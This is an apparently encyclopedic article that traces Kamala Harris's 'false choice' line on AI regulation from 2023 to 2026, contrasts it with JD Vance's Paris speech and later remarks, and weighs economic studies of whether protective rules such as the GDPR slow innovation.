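# Kamala Harris's "false choice" line on AI regulation and innovation

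## What Harris said in 2023, and where

On 1 November 2023, Kamala Harris, then vice president of the United States, gave a speech on artificial intelligence at the US Embassy in London. Near the end she said, "President Biden and I reject the false choice that suggests we can either protect ..." and added, "We can and we must do both." The official White House transcript contains both sentences. A false choice presents two options as the only ones, or as incompatible, when they are not. Harris was taking a position in a long argument over whether rules that protect people from AI also hold back the technology.

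The line also circulates without Biden's name, as "We reject the false choice". This wording appears in excerpts from the prepared text that Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, sent to reporters about half an hour before Harris began, so it is not a later misquotation. (A pool report is a set of notes that one journalist writes for the rest of the press corps.) The excerpts also put a call to act "swiftly" straight after the promise to do both, while in the speech as Harris gave it, that call comes in an earlier passage about passing laws.

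### Harris's part in AI policy

Harris, a former senator from California, had set up a privacy unit in the state's justice department when she was attorney general. Much of her work on AI in the White House was bringing people together. On 4 May 2023 she met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office, also took part, according to a White House readout (2023).

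In her *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023), Harris told the companies that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products and had to obey existing law. She added that she and Biden were prepared to advance new regulations and support new legislation so that everyone could "safely benefit from technological innovations". The statement expresses much of the same idea as the "false choice" line but does not use the phrase.

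In July the administration announced the voluntary commitments, safety promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies to Manage AI Risks* (2023) lists the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test the security of their systems before release, share information about managing risks and invest in cybersecurity. By November, 15 companies had signed. Some supporters of regulation thought promises were too weak. James Steyer, the head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said in PBS NewsHour's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on such pledges. The White House treated the promises as a first step, and its announcement,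 preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, also promised an executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation.

Biden signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023; Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. At the signing, Biden said he was using the Defense Production Act, a law that presidents invoke in emergencies, to require developers of the most powerful systems to tell the government about the large-scale systems they were building and share the results of independent safety tests. He said this would make companies "prove" that their systems were safe before anyone could use them, which sounds like a licensing rule, but the duties he then named were to report. Harris described the requirement more modestly in London, saying developers would submit their test results to the government "for review".

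Biden went through several other protective measures:

- The Department of Energy would work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security on defences against cyberattack.
- The Department of Commerce would help develop standards for watermarking and labelling AI-generated content.
- Landlords, federal contractors and federal programmes would get guidance on preventing bias in AI tools that affect housing, benefits and jobs.
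- The government would start a safety programme for AI in health care and report on AI's effects on the labour market.

He was less specific about innovation. He said the order would ensure that the United States led the world and attracted "the top talent". He also mentioned using AI to develop better and cheaper cancer drugs, and government help in developing new technology to protect privacy. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, described the order as an attempt to balance the needs of technology companies with national security and consumer rights.

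The order came two days before the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting that British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The summit focused on the risk from "frontier" AI, which Newsday's *Harris will attend an AI summit at a UK estate* describes as the most advanced general-purpose systems, whose dangers to the public are not yet known. Harris represented the United States.

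### July 2023: "consumers"

Harris used the line almost four months before she did so in London. On 12 July 2023 she met ten leaders of consumer, labor and civil rights organisations in her ceremonial office next to the White House. They included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions; Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; and Jo Ann Jenkins of AARP, which represents older Americans.

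The phrase was a planned message that a White House official had given reporters in advance, in a background note. According to the note, which appears in Gaynor (2023), *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*, Harris would call it a false choice to suggest that the country can "either advance innovation or protect consumers and rights", and doing both was a "collective duty". The note refers to "tomorrow's meeting", so it was probably drafted on 11 July.

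Harris then called rejecting the false choice between advancing innovation and protecting consumers a "guiding principle" of the administration, according to The Hill's *Harris huddles with civil rights leaders on AI* (2023). "We can do both," she said. In London, she put innovation second and changed "consumers" to "the public", a wider term that suited a speech about bioweapons and democracy as well as scams and hiring software. The White House readout of the July meeting has a third version, with "protecting Americans" as one side of the choice.

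Harris went on in July to give her fullest explanation of the line that year. "We should not dampen or in any way slow down innovation," she told the group, but she then limited this to innovation that can improve people's lives. She did not say how a regulator would tell that kind from the rest. The government, she added, also had to make sure that "we are not trampling on people's rights". Her remarks leaned further towards the companies' side than anything in the London speech, even though her audience was made up of advocates worried about AI.

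Her guests emphasized different ways to protect people. Prabhakar pointed out, in TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), that many of the harms people feared from AI "are already against the law", and that four federal agencies had told technology companies they would enforce the law. Wiley agreed that enforcement could do a lot, but she also wanted companies to find and prevent problems first, because "we'd rather prevent people from being harmed than litigate after they are". A promise to protect consumers covers both approaches, but they require very different work from a developer before a product goes on sale.

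At the same meeting, Harris also explained AI, saying "first of all, it's two letters" (Washington Examiner, *Kamala Harris explains AI at meeting*, 2023). Her explanation drew more mockery and attention than the policy line, and it circulated again in September 2026.

### The signing on 30 October

Harris did not use the phrase "false choice" at the signing of the executive order, though people often place it there. She spoke for about five minutes before introducing Biden.

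Two official texts of the event exist, and neither contains the phrase "false choice". The White House posted a transcript, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023). The compilation of presidential documents, which the Government Publishing Office maintains, has the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2023). Both give Harris's remarks from her greeting to her introduction of the president. The compilation's text is slightly fuller because it includes Biden's thanks to the businesses in the room after he had signed, but it has nothing more from Harris.

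Harris said that leaders in politics, business and civil society share "a moral, ethical, and societal duty" to make sure that AI develops in a way that protects the public from harm and lets everyone enjoy its benefits. She recalled the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in 2022, and the talks with AI companies that followed. She said that American companies "lead the world in AI innovation" and that the administration intended its domestic measures as a model for other countries. Biden came closest to the false-choice argument that afternoon when he said that the country had to govern AI both to "realize the promise" of the technology and to "avoid the risks".

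Two days later in London, Harris repeated the duty sentence almost word for word. She also reused her account of the Blueprint, the phrase about a minimum baseline of responsible practices, and the idea that technology with global impact calls for global action. This overlap makes it easy to attribute a sentence to the wrong speech. The White House release promoting the London speech also mentioned Monday's unveiling of the order, a few paragraphs below the "false choice" quotation.

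The Washington Times (2023) reported on 30 October that technology companies and free-market advocates were attacking the order for "potentially smothering innovation" and weakening the United States in the global AI race. Harris's line addresses that objection, which may be another reason why people wrongly place it at the signing.

She could have put the line in writing that day, but no such statement has turned up. Osukoya (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of October 30, 2023*, followed Harris to a different event that afternoon, the swearing-in of an advisory council on the African diaspora, and reported nothing from her about AI. A White House (2023) list of the year's press releases includes a fact sheet on the order under 30 October, but no statement by Harris. However, the list also omits the fact sheet on her London announcements, which certainly exists, and it does not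 cover social media. A post by Harris on the day of the signing therefore remains possible, though her spoken remarks are not in doubt.

### The argument of the London speech

The line came near the end of a 16-minute speech. Harris spent the first part on what "AI safety" should mean. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger "the very existence of humanity" and that they demanded global action. Then she turned to harms people were already suffering. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an older man when he loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, or for a family when a young father is imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that governments had to deal with the "full spectrum" of AI risk.

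Harris intended the speech to influence the summit's agenda. A White House official told reporters beforehand that many people in the debate wanted governments to concentrate on catastrophic threats, but that Harris believed governments "can and must address both categories of harm". She made the same kind of argument twice in the speech, saying that governments should address both present and future dangers and should pursue both protection and innovation.

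She began her case for regulation with the voluntary commitments, which she called "an initial step." More was needed, she said, because history had shown that without regulation and strong oversight "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over their customers' wellbeing, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. This charge was blunter than anything in her remarks at the signing, and it shows that she did not offer "both" as a reason to let the companies regulate themselves.

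Harris then asked Congress for legislation that "strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation". She said that the country did not need to wait for Congress, because many existing laws on privacy, transparency, accountability and consumer protection "are enforceable and currently apply to AI companies". She rejected the false choice immediately after this. In context, she was defending a particular programme of new statutes on top of existing ones, with the companies' promises as a minimum.

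Harris gave no evidence that such a programme would leave innovation unharmed. Her one illustration was her mother, who had been a breast cancer researcher at a publicly funded university and from whom Harris said she had learned "about the power of innovation to save lives". The example explains why she valued innovation but does not show that a safety rule can avoid slowing it, and she named no rule that had done so.

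The White House fact sheet for the trip lists her announcements: a new US AI Safety Institute to write guidelines and tests for dangerous capabilities, draft rules for the government's own use of AI, and more than $200 million from ten foundations for AI work in the public interest. It also refers to the July meeting, with "consumers' rights" in place of "the public".

The White House evidently wanted people to remember the "false choice" sentence, which appears at the top of the release that followed the speech, The American Presidency Project's *ICYMI* ("in case you missed it"). News outlets emphasized the other half of her argument. Among the headlines collected in the release, the *New York Times* led with existential harm that is "already here", and the Associated Press with her demand that governments immediately do more.

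### The embassy and the summit

Harris gave the London speech on the first day of the AI Safety Summit, but the speech was a separate event. *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen on the Vice President's and Second Gentleman's Travel* (Allen, 2023) had announced both engagements a week ahead: a major policy speech in London on 1 November and the summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November. Harris told the embassy audience, about 250 people from business, universities, civil society and foreign governments, that she would join Sunak's summit "tomorrow".

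*Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023) records that Harris attended two sessions at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles from London, alongside leaders such as Ursula von der Leyen of the European Union and Giorgia Meloni of Italy, and executives from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Reporters saw only the opening of the first session, in which she did not speak, and none of the second. An official's summary of her planned remarks for the sessions includes the "full spectrum" of risks and the "moral, ethical, and societal duty", but not the "false choice" line.

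Harris later blurred the two settings herself. In March 2024 she held a press call about new rules requiring each federal agency to check that its AI tools did not endanger people's rights or safety, publish a yearly list of its AI systems and appoint a chief AI officer. According to the White House transcript, she referred to the vision she had set out "at the AI Safety Summit in London". She opened her remarks with the duty sentence again but left out the line about the false choice.

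## Vance's Paris speech and the argument from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the argument over AI rules became part of the presidential campaign. In their July platform, Republicans promised to repeal the 2023 executive order, saying it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes left-wing ideas on the technology, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. This charge was narrower than the false choice Harris had rejected, since a party can believe that one order holds back innovation without believing that every protective rule does. Donald Trump ran on the platform with JD Vance, a senator from Ohio and former venture capitalist, as his running mate. Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate and lost in November.

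Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order that called for an AI action plan within 180 days. That plan was still unfinished when Vance spoke in Paris in February. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists the four priorities he announced there: keeping American AI the world's "gold standard", avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making sure its growth helps workers.

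### The Paris speech

Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted with Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", which had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago".

Vance said that people who meet to discuss a new technology are often "too risk averse", and that AI called for the opposite attitude. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He compared AI's promise with that of the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said this new industrial revolution would never happen if "overregulation" stopped innovators from taking risks. His reasoning seems to be that early rules do the most damage because they discourage experiments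 before anyone knows what the experiments are worth. He did not discuss the possible safety objection that early rules also do the most good, because they come before dangerous habits set in.

Vance cited two European Union laws as evidence but gave no figures for either. He said that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, smaller firms faced "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users. He also attacked the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for making companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". Unlike his complaint about the GDPR, this one is mainly about free speech and would stand even if the law cost companies nothing.

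Vance's example of the better course was the United States, where he said an "open regulatory environment" had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He added that more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world was expected to spend on AI in 2028 would probably go there. This is weak evidence about regulation, because the figure is a forecast and America has other advantages, some of which Vance mentioned, such as its strength in chip design. The United States had also kept its lead through almost 15 months under the executive order that his party blamed for hindering innovation. The lead might have grown faster without the order, but the forecast is not evidence that it would have.

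Vance then asked who was "most aggressively demanding" regulation, and said it was very often people with "an incumbent advantage in the market". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he argued, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. If every developer has to hire lawyers and run the same tests, a company with billions in revenue can easily absorb the expense, but a start-up may never launch. Vance promised that American law would keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else "on a level playing field", and that his administration would not "snuff out" start-ups and graduate students.

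The best-known line of Vance's speech came in a passage about energy. After complaining that some of America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids, he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ..." It would be won, he said, by building, from power plants to chip factories. He was talking about what AI physically needs as well as about rules.

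Vance qualified his argument near the end of the speech. He described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution, and said that such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty in the right ones. He suggested that AI was similar. He said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters" and that the focus should now be on opportunity.

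He also wanted government to protect American AI and chips from theft, block efforts by hostile states to use AI against other countries, give workers "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions and ensure that American AI systems were free of ideological bias. He accepted that the internet should be safe for children, and he even called for "international regulatory regimes", as long as they fostered AI instead of strangling it.

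### The declaration and the reactions

The United States did not sign the summit's closing statement, and neither did Britain, the host of the 2023 summit. More than 60 nations did, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, wrote that Vance had refused to sign it. The AP described a three-way split in Paris, with the United States favouring a hands-off approach, Europe tightening its rules and China expanding through state-backed companies.

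The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the address "powerful" in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. It praised the speech as a rejection of European regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology until they have good reason to think it safe. The institute preferred "permissionless innovation", which lets people try new things without asking first.

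The libertarian Cato Institute, another organisation that usually opposes regulation, criticised Vance sharply. In its summary of *The White House's Confused & Chilling Message on AI Regulation*, a podcast episode with the policy analyst Matt Mittelsteadt, it accused him of making "speech-threatening and trade-restricting demands" of future American AI systems. Two of his promises fit that description. He promised that the government would ensure AI is free of "ideological bias", which would require it to decide what counts as bias, and that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American-designed and American-made chips. Both promises would impose rules on developers, although he made them in a speech against excessive regulation.

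### Harris and Vance compared

Vance did not name Harris or Biden in the speech. An AP story, reproduced in Value the Markets' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation*, nevertheless reported that he "referred derisively" to a speech Harris had given at a summit two years earlier. In support, it quotes his opening remark about AI safety having been the title of a conference. That remark alludes to the AI Safety Summit, but Harris gave her speech at the US Embassy, not at the summit. The story also says Vance criticised Biden's administration as far too risk averse, while in the transcript he says this about "our response" at technology conferences in general. Both remarks can reasonably be read as digs at his predecessors, but the reference to Harris's speech is the AP's interpretation.

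The two speeches still cover much of the same ground.

| | Harris, London, November 2023 | Vance, Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | The "full spectrum" of harm, from faulty or biased software to bioweapons | Losing a new industry to overregulation; censorship; hostile states' use of AI |
| What companies do | Without strong oversight, some put profit before customers, communities and democracy | The largest may ask for safety rules that protect their own position |
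| What the law should do | Enforce existing statutes and add new ones that do not stifle innovation | Avoid "excessive" rules and treat large and small developers alike |
| Other countries | Governments should act together on present and future dangers | Governments should foster AI and stop "tightening the screws" on American companies |
| Evidence offered | The past conduct of technology companies; her mother's cancer research | European laws; a forecast of AI spending |

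Harris and Vance are closer on whether to regulate AI at all than their most famous lines suggest. Harris wanted laws that do not stifle innovation and Vance objected to excessive laws, which are compatible positions. They disagree about which rules are excessive, and neither offered a test. Vance named two European laws he disliked but did not say which parts of the 2023 order had gone too far.

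That omission matters because his objections fit some rules much better than others. The order's reporting requirement applied to developers of the most powerful systems, and few start-ups or graduate students build such systems. Vance's point about small firms is stronger against a law like the GDPR, which reaches ordinary businesses that handle personal data.

Harris and Vance can also both be right in their suspicions of the same company. A company that puts profit first, as Harris feared, will fight a rule that costs it money and support one that costs its rivals more, as Vance feared. Harris concluded that government needed stronger oversight, while Vance concluded that it should be wary of oversight that companies request. But a rule can both help an incumbent and protect the public, so knowing who asked for it does not settle whether it is a good rule.

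Vance argued that attention is limited and that governments were giving too much of it to safety. This differs somewhat from the choice Harris had called false, in which a country must give up safety to have innovation. To answer him, Harris would have had to show that current dangers were serious enough to deserve the attention, and that governments could pursue both safety and innovation in practice as well as in principle.

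### Harris at HumanX

Harris repeated her line less than a month later. On 9 March 2025, by then out of office, she spoke with Nuno Sebastião, head of the technology company Feedzai, at HumanX, an AI industry conference in Las Vegas. Tech Brew's *Policymakers weigh in on the future of US AI regulation* (2025) quotes her as saying that the idea that innovation and safety are at odds "is an absolute false choice", and that "we can and we must have both". She warned that the United States could lose a particular moment to lead on both innovation and "global stability and safety". Tech Brew contrasted her remarks with Vance's speech, but its report does not quote her mentioning him.

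HumanX's *Center Stage Recaps*, the organiser's account, misstates the line. It says Harris denied that balancing the two goals is a false choice, which taken literally would mean she had changed her mind. This is clearly a slip, because the recap then quotes her as saying "we can and we must have both".

Harris also told the audience of hundreds of technology professionals why she thought her argument was not getting through. She said, adding that she was generalising, that the industry had become "highly skeptical of the role of government", partly because it saw government as only "an impediment to innovation" and partly because some people in the industry had begun to ask whether government mattered at all. "On both sides, we've got to fix this," she said. Her Las Vegas remarks described a breakdown of trust that both sides had to repair, whereas in London she had blamed companies that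 chose profit over safety.

According to HumanX, Harris also said that 70% of Americans did not trust AI, because of fears about misinformation and jobs, and called for retraining workers. She complained that Congress had still not taken significant action. She also wanted international rules for AI like those for the sea and for space, an idea she returned to in 2026.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the bipartisan AI task force in the House of Representatives, spoke at the same conference. He opposed Europe's single comprehensive law and preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own industries. He criticised Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, but he hoped that Trump's action plan would keep the "common sense" parts of the revoked order. He also saw room for agreement on technical standards, ways of evaluating AI, and sexual images made or shared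 without consent. Like Harris, he wanted Congress to act soon, in his case so that a federal law could override state laws before companies faced a patchwork of them.

### Vance in 2026

By September 2026 AI companies were asking for rules. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that people might lose control of AI and that developers should slow down. He proposed independent oversight of how companies develop their models, industry-wide regulation and a global agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him, according to a report from the Chinese news site ifeng, *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像"特洛伊木马"，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026).

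Reporters asked Vance about these calls on 14 September. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not name any companies or explain what they hoped to gain, but the remark closely follows what he had said in Paris about incumbents.

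The suspicion is harder to apply here than in 2025. Oversight of how frontier models are developed would fall first on the companies that were asking for it, and a slowdown would reduce their sales. They could still benefit if the rules kept out smaller rivals or preserved their lead. Vance did not discuss the details that would determine whether the proposal was a Trojan horse, such as who would have to comply and how large a developer would have to be for the rules to apply.

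Vance was much more open to regulation than he had been in Paris. He said the dangers were "something that we're concerned by" and that the administration wanted "to make sure that we regulate smartly". He hoped Congress and the White House would agree on any regulatory regime so that it would last. He was cautious because of China, saying the United States had to "stay ahead of the curve", and he did not endorse a pause.

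This was also milder than the president's position. On the same day, Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). Vance had already sounded uneasy about parts of the technology, telling the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford that there was some "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around certain AI practices. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) connected this remark with his discomfort at people treating AI as a person, and contrasted it with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres.

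Two days after the "Trojan horse" remark, Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reported his blunter complaint that AI developers were demanding global governance while continuing to build the advanced systems that worried them. The charge about incumbents was that they were seeking an unfair advantage in bad faith, but this one could be true of developers who sincerely fear what they are recklessly building. If it is true, it is a reason for more oversight.

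Galbraith (2026) was unconvinced by the change of tone. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, a commentary for the left-leaning magazine *Salon*, he called it a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

In early October Vance compared the alarm about AI, and governments' attempts to regulate it, with the official response to the Covid-19 pandemic. The Russian outlets Vedomosti and AiF reported the remark on 2 October, in *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) and *Вэнс сравнил ажиотаж вокруг ИИ с пандемией COVID-19* (2026) respectively. He presumably meant that frightened governments can impose measures that do more harm than the danger they fear. He made a similar argument in Paris, using the GDPR as his example.

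### Harris in Seoul

On 14 October 2026 Harris spoke at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul. "My concern is that the window is shutting," she said of the chance to put safeguards in place. She described three existential dangers: cybersecurity threats, weapons that use AI, and systems that escape human control. She said governments and companies had to act immediately, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026).

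Her list of dangers had changed since 2023. In London she had stretched the word "existential" to cover harms to individual people, such as the loss of a health plan. The three dangers she named in Seoul are all large-scale, including loss of control, which Amodei had warned about a month before. Vance saw AI developers as a Trojan horse, but Harris thought governments needed them. If there were to be any safeguards, she said, "they have to be at the table".

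Harris's main proposal in the Reuters report is that the United States should work with China on international rules and standards for AI. She said rivalry between the two countries should not rule out cooperation on shared risks, and called for "healthy and robust competition, but not conflict". Vance had used competition with China as a reason to be careful about regulating, while Harris treated China's agreement as something that would make regulation work. That agreement would also weaken the objection that American rules simply hand the lead to a rival. She did not explain how either government would check that the other was following the rules.

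She may also have proposed a federal body to oversee AI and a treaty to regulate its development, according to NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026). The station labels the item as AI-assisted, and the Reuters report mentions neither proposal, so both need better confirmation, though a treaty would fit with her comparison to maritime and space law at HumanX.

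The Reuters report does not contain the phrase "false choice", so Harris's latest clear use of it was at HumanX, 19 months earlier. Reuters quoted only a few sentences from the event, so she may have said it there too. Either way, her emphasis had changed from reassuring people in 2023 who feared that safeguards would hold back innovation to warning in Seoul that it might soon be too late for safeguards. That warning would matter even to someone who believes safeguards slow innovation. At the time, Harris was campaigning for Democrats in the midterm elections, and she said she had not decided whether to run for president in 2028.

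## Do rules that protect the public slow innovation?

Harris's line can mean at least three things. The most modest is that some rules protect people while innovation continues. A stronger reading is that rules that protect people never reduce innovation. It could also mean that good rules increase innovation, for example by making people trust a product enough to use it.

When Harris said "We can and we must do both", she made only the modest claim that protecting the public is compatible with advancing innovation. In the same London speech, according to the White House transcript, she asked Congress for a law that makes AI safer "without stifling innovation", which implies that some laws would stifle it. Her remark in July 2023 that government should not "in any way slow down innovation" comes closer to promising protection with no loss of innovation, but she was describing an aim.

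The modest claim, that a rule can protect the public while innovation continues, is easy to defend, because a single protective rule in an industry that kept inventing would prove it. For the same reason, it doesn't help much in choosing between rules. Suppose a rule saves ten people a year from wrongly losing their health insurance but delays a good cancer test by two years. The rule protects people and researchers go on inventing, so the government has done "both". It is probably still a bad rule, especially if one with a shorter delay would have protected the same ten people. A rule can also be worth having even if it slows innovation. Most people accept this about drug trials, which delay every new medicine.

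### Compliance costs and company size

Suppose a government requires every AI developer to run safety tests that cost $1 million a year. A developer with an annual budget of $1 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while one with a budget of $5 million would spend 20%. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, each developer gives up five engineers to pay for the tests, but the smaller one could afford only 25 in total.

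The result changes if the rule applies only to companies with budgets of $50 million or more:

| Annual budget | Share spent if the rule covers everyone | Share spent if it starts at $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | 0% |
| $50 million | 2% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Vance's point about incumbents therefore holds for a rule that costs every company the same. With the threshold, the incumbent pays $1 million and the start-up pays nothing, so the incumbent keeps its advantage only over mid-sized companies. California used a threshold in SB 53, its 2025 safety law for the most advanced AI models. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

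Vance wanted governments to be suspicious when incumbents ask for rules. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, recommend similar suspicion when large incumbents ask governments to remove rules and smaller, younger firms want to keep them. Those may be the rules that let newcomers compete. (Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, as did several European regulators.)

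Thresholds have drawbacks too. An exempt start-up might build something as dangerous as anything an incumbent makes. And a company with a budget of $49 million might prefer to stay small if growing by another million would bring it under the rule.

French companies seem to have reacted in this way to labour law. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) studied companies with around 50 employees, the point at which their legal duties increase sharply. These duties include setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, forming a health and safety committee and appointing a union representative. The economists followed 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007 and used patents to measure innovation. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, except for a dip just below 50 employees.

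Firms near the threshold could differ from others for some unrelated reason, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their exports grew. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past the threshold.

The economists then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They observed the dip below 50 employees in the data, but the 5.7% depends on their model's assumptions. The lost inventions also tend to be minor. The dip is barely visible among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most, perhaps because only a big invention is worth crossing the threshold for.

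The main objection to applying this study to AI is that it concerns labour rules, which cost a firm the same whatever it invents and so cannot steer it towards safer products as a technology rule might. Patents are also a poor measure of software innovation, because much software is never patented. But the study is good evidence that a size threshold can discourage firms just below it from growing and inventing, so exempting small companies does not completely prevent a rule from slowing innovation.

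### Apps after the GDPR

The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, is closer to the kind of rule Harris was defending. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, using new apps as its measure of innovation. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%.

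The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of use, so consumers lost little when they went. Janßen and colleagues were more concerned about apps that developers never launched. They argued that nobody can reliably tell which apps will succeed, so if developers launch half as many, they will produce far fewer hits. The data largely fit this argument, since the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, close to the fall in new apps overall.

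The economists estimated from these figures that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they get from apps. The loss fell to 17.5% when they assumed instead that developers can predict success a little. Both are projections for a distant future in which every app dates from after the law.

The study has no real control group, because the GDPR covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is. Apps disappeared at similar rates around the world. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store, while the averages in six other countries, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. This could mean that the GDPR changed the app market almost everywhere, or that something else did.

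Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) had another explanation for the drop in apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with newer versions of Android, and it then removed many that developers had not updated. It was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, which looks more like a clear-out by Google than thousands of separate decisions by developers. Apple had always removed outdated apps from its store, and the total there did not drop in the same way.

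This is a strong objection to blaming the GDPR for the disappearances, but it does not rule out that the law reduced the number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. In their 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven reported choosing not to launch an app they had already developed. However, new apps on the Play Store kept falling, from roughly 200,000 a quarter before the law to about 60,000 in 2020. The law's effect may have grown, or the app market may have been shrinking for other reasons.

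The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, though by how much is unclear. If so, it is a counterexample to the claim that protective rules never reduce innovation. The more modest claim, that innovation can continue under rules that protect the public, still holds, because developers were launching about 100,000 apps a quarter in late 2018, and the new apps were somewhat less intrusive. About 50% of new apps asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission before the law, compared with 44% afterwards, although part of that decline had started earlier. The economists were reluctant to judge from their results alone whether the GDPR was a good law.

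### Why Europe lags

In Paris, Vance had treated Europe as a warning about regulation in general. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* contrasts his speech with the work of Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, agrees that Europe is far behind. European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, and American companies 73%. But she attributes the gap mainly to four other causes:

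- Europe has 24 official languages and many differing national laws, which make it hard for a company to expand across the continent.
- European start-ups have less access to risk capital.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks.
- Europe does less than the United States to attract skilled immigrants.

Harris's best evidence is the timing of Europe's rules. When Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, Europe had few digital rules, and its law on platforms' liability closely resembled America's. Europe produced no equivalent of either company, and its strict rules cannot be the reason because they came later.

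Bradford also points out that European rules have mostly affected large American companies, which have kept innovating. This is weaker evidence, because those companies are the best able to pay for compliance. America's 500 largest companies had spent about $16 million each on complying with the GDPR by May 2018, more than the whole budget of many start-ups. Bradford accepts that compliance costs are a heavier burden for small firms, including many European ones, and that some may leave the market or never enter it.

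The main objection to her account is that she does not measure how much each cause contributes, which she concedes is hard to do. Her argument about timing also cannot show whether the GDPR held back companies that started after 2018. She measures success mostly by companies' size and market value, along with investment and patents, so a law could prevent many small products without changing her figures much. However, she doubts that every lost app was a lost innovation, since some were probably copies of others.

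Bradford's evidence makes regulation a poor explanation for Europe's failure to produce a Google, but she largely agrees with Vance that regulation burdens small firms.

### Rules that encourage innovation

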